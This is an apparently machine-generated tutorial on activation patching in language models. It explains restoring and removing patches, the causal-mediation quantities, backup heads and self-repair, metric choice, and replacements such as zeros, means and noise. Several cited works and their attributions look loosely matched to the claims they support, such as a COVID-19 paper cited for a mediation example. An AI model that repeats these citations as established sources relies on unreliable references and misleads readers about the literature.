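# Telling causal mediation from disruption in activation patching experiments

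## What activation patching is, and two explanations of a changed output

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given output. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites part of its internal state partway through, and compares the output with what the network produces without the change. Most activation patching research concerns language models. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

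Many older tools observe a network without changing it. A probing classifier, for example, is a small model trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as its length, from the numbers inside a larger network. If it succeeds, the information is in the network, but the network may never use it. Patching can provide evidence of causation, because if replacing a part changes the output, that part must have some causal connection to the output. But the change alone doesn't show whether the part carries the information the experimenter is looking for or the replacement disrupted the network at a sensitive place.

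### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers.

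*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each layer as attention followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one position uses only the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and outputs a weighted mixture of information from them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads working in parallel in each layer, for a total of 144. The MLP block is a small conventional network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

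Neither component replaces the vector it works on. Each one computes something and adds it to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this total as a communication channel that all the components share. In symbols,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP block adds. The plus signs matter for patching. An experimenter can swap one head's contribution while everything else that has gone into the total flows on around it, unchanged.

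An activation is any of these intermediate values: the residual stream at some layer and position, the output of one head, or the output of an MLP block. The site of a patch is the component or layer, and the token positions, where the patch is applied. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

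### Three runs and a score

The usual teaching example, as worded in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and worked out in some detail how GPT-2 small performs it. The model scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

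A patching experiment on this sentence takes three runs.

In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the original sentence and stores the activations. The corrupted run changes one word, so that the prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Almost everything else stays the same, including the language, the shop setting, and the need for a name, so any difference inside the model comes from which name the sentence repeats. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation at a chosen site (say, the output of one head in layer 9 at the last token) with the stored clean one. The later layers then compute from a mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

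To score the result, researchers commonly take the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This logit difference ignores anything that makes the model favour names in general, because such a change raises both logits equally. With invented numbers, the three runs might come out like this:

| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
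| Corrupted | 11.5 | 14.5 | −3.0 |
| Patched | 13.7 | 12.5 | 1.2 |

The raw shift from −3.0 to 1.2 means little until one knows how far it could have gone. So researchers divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do throughout their comparison of the method's variants:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.2 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{4.2}{7.0} = 0.6$$

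A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean preference, and 1 means it restored all of it. Scores can fall outside this range. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently reduce the model's preference for the right name, and restoring such a head can give a negative score. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads produces a map in which the few heads where the patch mattered appear bright against a dark background.

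Part of any recovery score on this pair of prompts can come from weakening the wrong answer, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that this head carries 60 per cent of the answer. Suppose a patch erased every trace of both names and left the model with no preference between them. The logit difference would be 0, and the recovery score would be 3.0/7.0, or 0.43, although the patch had restored no information about Mary.

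### Restoring and removing

The experiment above is a restoring patch, in which the experimenter puts clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. In a removing patch, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one activation, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Papers usually call the first denoising and the second noising or ablation. Removal is the older idea. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace it to deleting a component to see whether the output gets worse, and treat patching as a generalisation in which the replacement comes from a run on some other input.

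The two directions can give different results for the same component, and both can be right. Suppose that two heads each copy "Mary" to the last position and that either one is enough. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run recovers the answer, so that head looks important. Removing it from the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still copies the name, so it looks unimportant. If the model needs both heads at once, removing either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. Something like the first case occurs in GPT-2 small, which has what Wang and colleagues named backup name mover heads. These do little for this task until someone disables the heads that normally copy the name, and then they copy it instead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two directions estimate different causal quantities,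 so a result from restoring a component can't substitute for a result from removing it.

### Where the method came from

In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied mediation analysis, a method from medical and social statistics, to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They illustrate the method with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In language models, Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators.

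Their test case was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4 per cent and "he" about 3.1 per cent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were about 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To find out how much of this change one neuron mediates, they kept the sentence about the nurse, set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the odds changed. This change is the neuron's indirect effect. Medical researchers can't measure indirect effects as directly, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, as they could run a model on the same sentence under different conditions. The effects were concentrated in a few attention heads. On one dataset, intervening on ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

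Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where a model stores facts. They called their version causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name. Then they restored single internal states to their clean values. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7 points. This was a large effect for a single vector in a 48-layer model, and it did much to make the method popular.

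The result also depends on how one corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher when they added noise than when they swapped in a different subject. They suspect that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms by giving the layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is tentative, and they do not call the earlier peak an illusion. But a patch could disrupt the model in the same way.

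### Mediation and disruption

A site mediates an effect when the input influences the output through the information that the site's activation carries. If the head in layer 9 mediates the choice of name, then the clean activation changes the output because it contains specific information, such as the identity of Mary, that later layers use. The other explanation is disruption, in which the output changes because the patch disturbed the computation, regardless of what the inserted activation contains.

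A removing patch may change the output just by damaging the model. Overwriting the early layers with zeros can wreck performance, for example, but that wouldn't show that those layers store the name Mary. It is harder to see how damage from a restoring patch could produce the right answer by accident, but this can also happen, as an invented case shows.

A model correctly answers "What is 38 + 17?" with 55, but answers 65 when the line "My friend says it is 65" comes before the question. The run without the friend's line is the clean run, and the run with it is the corrupted run. An experimenter copies the output of one attention head at the last token of the clean run to the same place in the corrupted run, and the model answers 55 again.

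One explanation is mediation. In the clean run, the head moves the finished sum to the last position. The friend's line prevents this, and the patch restores the sum. The other explanation is that the head plays no part in addition. It copies a 65 from the friend's line, and the copied 65 overrides the sum, which other parts of the model still compute. Overwriting the head's output removes the 65, so the model outputs the sum. The clean activation works well for this, but a vector of random numbers or zeros might work just as well.

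Both accounts predict the observed result, so repeating the clean patch on a thousand sums would measure the recovery rate precisely but would not show which account is right. Separating them requires a patch that cannot contain 55, such as random numbers of the same overall size. If the random numbers also restore the answer, the clean activation's content was not needed. If they fail, that favours mediation, but not conclusively, because random numbers can do damage of their own that hides a recovery.

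This happens in real experiments. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, found a site in a 7-billion-parameter model where clean activations restored the right answer on 40 per cent of arithmetic problems and random ones on 42 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a patch may recover the score "for an accidental reason" and recommends control interventions. Some experimenters now run them routinely. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports patches in both directions on 512 questions and three small open models, and compares each effect with that of random perturbations of equal norm (vector length). It also includes a control that replaces an activation with itself. This should change nothing, so if the output changes, the code has a fault.

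In the arithmetic case, the head mediates something even under the second explanation, because the friend's bad hint affects the answer through it. An experimenter who wanted to know how the hint affects the answer has found a real part of the route, but one who concludes from the same data that the head carries the sum is wrong. A claim that a head mediates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the head mediates.

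### The order of work

To tell mediation from disruption, the experimenter should therefore write down a claim before running the model. The claim should specify the difference between inputs, the output, the site, and what the activation there supposedly carries. "This head matters" is too vague for any control to count against it. The claim also determines which replacement to use, since an activation from a carefully matched prompt removes one fact, while zeros remove everything the site held. The controls then patch activations from other sources into the same site on the same prompts. Their results will differ somewhat from the clean patch's by chance alone, so the experimenter needs an interval on that difference and must decide beforehand how small a difference will count as negligible.

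Few people know the right site in advance, so they try every head or every layer and keep the best. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the best of 144 heads will look good partly through luck. The problem is much worse for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion candidate sites in one 70-billion-parameter model with a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Sites found by search need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

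Even if a site passes, the result supports only a claim about one behaviour on one family of prompts. Faithful localisation, which means identifying the parts that compute the behaviour, requires more evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* looks for agreement among several results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. These checks come last because, if patching in random numbers restores the behaviour equally well, the original patch is not evidence for localisation.

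## Stating the causal claim before patching

One pair of prompts and one site give four scores, from the clean run, the corrupted run, a restoring patch and a removing patch. A causal claim about the site is a claim about differences between these scores, so it helps to give each score its own symbol.

Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input, $M$ the component at the site, and $Y$ the score taken from the output. $M(a)$ is the component's activation in the clean run. $Y(a', M(a))$ is then the score of a restoring patch, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score of a removing patch. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take five quantities from mediation analysis and define them for patching:

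| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | What changing the whole input does |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | What the clean run loses under a removing patch |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | What the corrupted run gains from a restoring patch |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | What the clean input achieves while the component stays corrupted |
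| Interaction (INT) | $Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$ | How much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model |

It follows that TE = PIE + PDE + INT, and that NIE = PIE + INT. A removing patch and a restoring patch therefore give the same number only when the interaction is zero. Two invented heads, with the same clean and corrupted scores, show how far apart the numbers can be:

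| | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Removed | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that relies on others | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Head with a backup | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The head that relies on others adds only 1 point to the corrupted run, but the clean run loses 3 points without it. The other 2 points appear only when the head and the rest of the model both have clean activations. The head with a backup has an interaction of −4 because it and its backup can each supply the same 4 points, and adding their separate effects counts those points twice.

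An effect can come entirely from interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two act together against a disease. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

The names often cause confusion. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural indirect effect (NIE) by holding the input at its reference value and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the other input. In patching terms this is a restoring patch, so Pearl's NIE is the PIE in the table above. Robins and Greenland had called the corresponding direct effect "pure" in 1992, and Pearl kept their definition but renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Two papers can both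 report an NIE for opposite patches, so it is safer to state which activation went into which run.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A restoring patch tests whether the clean activation at a site is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, given everything else in the corrupted run. A removing patch tests whether that activation is necessary in the clean run, although the behaviour may also disappear because the replacement disrupts the run. The head with a backup is sufficient but not necessary, while the head that relies on other heads is mostly necessary but sufficient for only a quarter of the effect.

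Sufficiency is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the activation at a late site already reflects the computation of all the layers before it. Restoring the residual stream at the last token after the last layer recovers the clean answer exactly, in any transformer and on any task, but this doesn't show that the last layer computed the answer. Sufficiency also doesn't establish what the activation carries. In the arithmetic example with the friend's bad hint, the PIE would be large and positive on either explanation. The "pure" in PIE means that the effect travels only through the component, and implies nothing about the content.

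Both tests also fail to detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. A head that helps the model recognise English text has much the same output on the John-and-Mary sentence and its corrupted version, so swapping one output for the other changes little, even if the model depends heavily on that head.

### Why transformers produce interaction

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, which is everything else in the residual stream, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Patching the component leaves the bypass unchanged. Let $h$ be the component's contribution to the stream, $r$ the bypass at that point, and $\Psi$ the computation from there to the score. If primes mark values from the corrupted run, the clean score is $\Psi(r + h)$, the restored score is $\Psi(r' + h)$, and the removed score is $\Psi(r + h')$.

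If $\Psi$ only took weighted sums, the two contributions would add up separately and INT would be zero. But later layers contain attention, MLPs and normalisation, none of which is a weighted sum. In a toy version with single numbers, the component and the bypass each contribute 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the later layers square the sum of their inputs. The four scores are then 4, 0, 1 and 1, the same as those of the head that relies on others. If the later layers instead reach their maximum of 4 as soon as their summed input reaches 1, the scores become 4, 0, 4 and 4. The component then looks as if it had a backup, but the toy has no backup mechanism, and the scores match only because the later layers saturate.

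Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the change of input moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the bypass, and the last factor is the maximum curvature of $\Psi$ over the region spanned by the four runs. In the squaring example, the factors are 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction equals the bound. For a real model, INT can be calculated directly from the four scores, without computing the curvature. The bound is more useful for explaining why interaction will be small when the two prompts produce nearly the same activations, or when the later layers are close to linear between those activations.

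Compiled models often meet the linearity condition. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the right answer in advance. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can therefore arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed, as when it compares two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction at any component on any input in 99 of 129 compiled programs, so a method can pass this benchmark without being tested on interaction.

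### How much the two directions disagree

The same researchers ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
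| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (a war "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"), start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

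The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small are the most informative, because the model and task are the same and only the corrupted prompt differs. The bound explains the general trend but not every figure, because the gender-bias prompts also differ very little and their correlation is only 0.603. The lowest figures may also look worse than they are, because a rank correlation over all heads weights the order of heads that do almost nothing as heavily as the order of those that matter, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads.

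Still, the disagreement extends to important heads. These are some results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover: copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
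| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction: helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition: steers name movers off the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover: lowers the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H6 has the second-highest PIE of all 144 heads, but it ranks 142nd by NIE because removing it from the clean run slightly improves the answer. L5H5 ranks second by NIE but has almost no effect when restored alone in the corrupted run. This makes sense because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the heads that would use L5H5's signal lack the other inputs they need.

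Neither ranking recovers all 26 heads of the circuit that Vaidvanathan and colleagues used as their reference. The circuit's nine early heads, which detect the repetition, are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, is in the top 26 by PIE. Four of the backup heads instead rank higher by PIE (between 4th and 12th) than by NIE (between 15th and 128th).

Narrower prompts would bring the rankings together, but when only the names are swapped, even NIE leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so researchers should state whether a claim concerns the average across prompts or the typical prompt.

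### Backup heads and self-repair

A negative interaction (INT) is not reliable evidence of a backup, as both the toy model with saturated later layers and GPT-2 small show. If a head stands in for the name movers, removing it should matter more once the name movers are gone. For three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, it makes almost no difference, although all three have negative INT. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed first. Finding a backup therefore requires patching a group of components.

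The MLPs in layers 1 and 2 also partly compensate for each other on the greater-than task. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but removing both at once lowers it by 1.107.

Group effects can also run the opposite way. Removing the 26 circuit heads from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. The drop is smaller with all heads removed on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result is not an artifact of averaging. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them as well recovers about 1.1. The damage from removing the circuit therefore comes partly from the remaining heads, which makes it harder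 to judge how specific the circuit is.

Other researchers have studied compensation as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared how much each layer adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer with how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced. (This direct contribution is a property of the component, unlike PDE, which is the effect of the input through paths that bypass the component.) For the middle layers, later parts of the model compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

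Part of the repair comes from a later attention layer increasing its own contribution. Another part comes from late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, and lower it less when its lead is smaller. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

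Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text rather than on one task, and found self-repair in several families of models. It was partial on average and very noisy. For the same head it could be almost absent on one token and, on another, large enough to leave the model better off than before. They also traced some of it to a step that performs no task. Before unembedding, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains grows. The change in the answer's logit, if nothing else responds, is

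$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a logit of 20, a head that contributed 0.5 of it, and a scaling factor that changes by just 2 per cent. The result is 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11, and about four-fifths of the loss has disappeared through arithmetic alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They had at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose. They now suspect that many cases are side effects of putting the model into states no input would produce, a danger that depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

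A small effect from a removing patch is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. This problem does less harm to circuit-finding. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error seldom changes which ones stand out. Borderline components are the most likely to be misclassified.

### Is interaction a flaw or a finding?

Interaction is informative, though someone who wants to know what a head contributes by itself will see it as contamination. Epidemiologists have had the same reaction to the equivalent term in their own studies. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue against that reaction with medical examples of two kinds of damage that a doctor would want to tell apart. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer,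 but if the reflux stops, the inflammation heals and the danger passes. The inflammation does harm only while its cause is present, so this is pure interaction, with a PIE of zero. Radiation that damages the gonads causes infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of language models, and I expect most experimenters to find it persuasive once they see the figures for L5H5.

 

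Its PIE of 0.020 accurately describes the effect of the head alone, but is nearly useless for understanding how the model finds the name. Interaction becomes a flaw when a paper measures one direction and words its conclusion as though it had measured the other. Anyone who already has the clean run, the corrupted run and one patched run can report both directions and calculate INT with just one more patched run. INT won't separate mediation from disruption, though, because a replacement that disrupts the later layers can interact with the rest of the model as strongly as one that removes a name.

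### Choosing the output measure

All five quantities depend on what $Y$ measures. The usual options are the logit difference, the probability of the correct answer, and accuracy. Probability is nonlinear in the logits, and accuracy applies a threshold, so either can create interaction that isn't present in the logits.

In a hypothetical model that considers only two names, a head and a bypass each add 3 points to the logit difference, independently of each other. The corrupted run starts at −2 on an easy prompt and at −4 on a hard one.

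| Prompt and measure | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Removed | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, logit difference | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy, probability | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| Easy, right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard, logit difference | 2 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard, probability | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
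| Hard, right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The head does the same thing on both prompts, but when answers are scored only as right or wrong, it seems to have a perfect backup on the easy prompt and to be useless on its own on the hard one. A threshold can also exaggerate small effects, since a patch that moves the logit difference from −0.1 to 0.1 gets full credit, while one that moves it from −3 to −0.1 gets none.

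Probability can also miss heads that hurt performance, as Zhang and Nanda found when they looked for the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. When they swapped the names, the corrupted model gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the metric missed one of the two heads, L11H10. When they used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the metric missed both heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both.

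The choice of measure can even change which token position seems to matter more. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens of a subject's name and compared the last token with the middle ones. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the total effect at the last token was 1.74 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

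The logit difference is therefore the best default for finding and comparing sites, provided the experimenter also reports the two logits separately. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a patch raised the difference just by weakening the wrong answer. A third option, KL divergence, compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It detects changes that a single pair of names would miss, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is reasonable when the claim is about right answers, as it often is in arithmetic, and it is more informative when reported with the underlying logits.

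A claim about L9H9, written before the experiment, might then read: "On sentences of the John-and-Mary kind, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version, restoring the output of L9H9 raises the mean logit difference by at least 1, mainly by raising the logit of the right name, because that output carries the name's identity. Removing the output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by less than half as much as restoring it raises it." It would count against the claim if the gain came mainly from a fall in the wrong name's logit, or if an activation that carried no name produced an equal gain.

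## Choosing what to put in place of a removed activation

So far, the replacement activation in a removing patch has come from the corrupted run, but there are other options. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The experimenter therefore has to choose a replacement, which also enters the computation. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of the old activation or the presence of the new one.

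Researchers commonly choose among six replacements:

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it inserts | When it creates states unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component adds, including what it adds on every input | Zeros, which may be far from any real output | When the usual output is far from zero |
| Mean over many inputs | Whatever varies from input to input | The average output | When real outputs form separate clusters and the average falls between them |
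| Output on a random other input (resampling) | Everything specific to this input | Facts about the other input | When those facts contradict the rest of the run |
| Output on a minimally changed input (counterfactual) | Only what the change altered | The changed fact, such as another name | Less often, because nearly everything else agrees |
| Gaussian noise | An unknown share of the information | Random values | Nearly always, if the noise is large |
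| Loss-minimising constant (optimal) | Everything specific to this input | The constant that does least harm on average | Probably less often than zeros, but without a guarantee |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a replacement a total ablation if it does not depend on the current input. Zeros, means, resampled outputs and optimal constants all qualify. The output on a minimally changed prompt does not, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original. Adding noise doesn't qualify either, because the result still depends on the original values.

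### Why zero is not neutral

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing the output with zeros is the same as deleting the component. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, rely on this to shrink models. But the later layers learned their weights with the component in place, and they depend on its usual output even when that output says nothing about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the point by splitting a head's output into two parts:

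$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between its output on input $x$ and that average. Only $\delta(x)$ varies with the input. Replacing the output with its mean removes $\delta(x)$ and leaves $\mu$, while replacing it with zeros removes both.

Suppose that a head outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9 when it is plural. A later layer subtracts 10 and doubles the result, so the score is +2 for singular and −2 for plural. Setting the head's output to zero gives a score of −20, which is a plural signal ten times as strong as any real sentence produces. Setting it to its mean of 10 gives a score of 0, which favours neither singular nor plural.

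Something similar happens in real models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines a few residual stream values that are vastly larger than the rest. Setting them to zero at one layer of Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B made its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) infinite on all three text collections tested. When the same values were set to their averages instead, the model worked normally, with a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary-sized values also did no harm.

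These values carry almost no information about the text, but an experimenter who tried only zeros would conclude that they carry vital information. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that if perplexity barely changes when the mean replaces the values, they are roughly constant across inputs and work like bias terms, the fixed offsets that many network layers add. Setting them to zero therefore produced infinite perplexity by disrupting the model rather than by removing vital information.

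Zero is still the right replacement for measuring the effect of switching a component off entirely, as in pruning. *Thinking Sparks!* zeroes attention heads for this purpose and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model relies on them, as tested by complete removal.

### Means, borrowed outputs and matched prompts

Replacing an activation with its mean avoids the worst of this, but the mean may not resemble any real output. If a head encoded the twelve months as points on a circle, the mean would be the centre, which doesn't represent any month. Later layers might ignore it or respond to it in a way they wouldn't respond to any real month.

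A resampled output is always one that the component can produce, but it carries information about a different input. In the singular–plural example, a resampled 9 might be inserted when every other component indicates a singular subject, and this contradiction could itself disrupt the model's computation.

An activation from a minimally changed prompt reduces the conflict, because the two runs contain nearly the same information. It is also the most precise replacement, since it removes only the fact that differs. However, Li and Janson point out that someone has to design the prompt pairs by hand for each task, and that some behaviours have no suitable pair.

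### Gaussian noise

Adding noise doesn't require a matched prompt, so Meng and colleagues could use it on a thousand unrelated facts. Most of the evidence about its side effects comes from experiments like theirs, which add noise to the words of the prompt and then restore activations inside the model.

Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 small to see why noise and name swaps gave different maps. On clean John-and-Mary sentences, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had hidden which name was repeated and had also stopped the heads from working normally.

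The damage limited what a patch could repair. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one helpful head look harmful. L0H10 normally helps detect the repeated name, but under noise its effect was clearly negative on two of the three output measures. Swaps produced no such effect.

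These results date from 2023 and come from a small model. Zhang and Nanda advise swapping words wherever possible and using noise only when no word of matching length and type exists. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise. Because noise doesn't always exaggerate, there is no simple correction for older results.

### Deletion and spoofing

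Li and Janson divide the harm from replacing an activation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the original activation carried about the input, while spoofing is the harm from the information the replacement introduces. The replacement may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with other activations in the run and produce states that never arose in training. Researchers testing mediation are usually interested in deletion.

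The singular–plural example shows how different the two can be. Suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common, and measure harm by the average squared change in the score:

| Replacement | Score for a singular subject (normally +2) | Score for a plural subject (normally −2) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −20 | −20 | 404 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Random other input | +2 or −2 | +2 or −2 | 8 |
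| Input with the opposite number | −2 | +2 | 16 |

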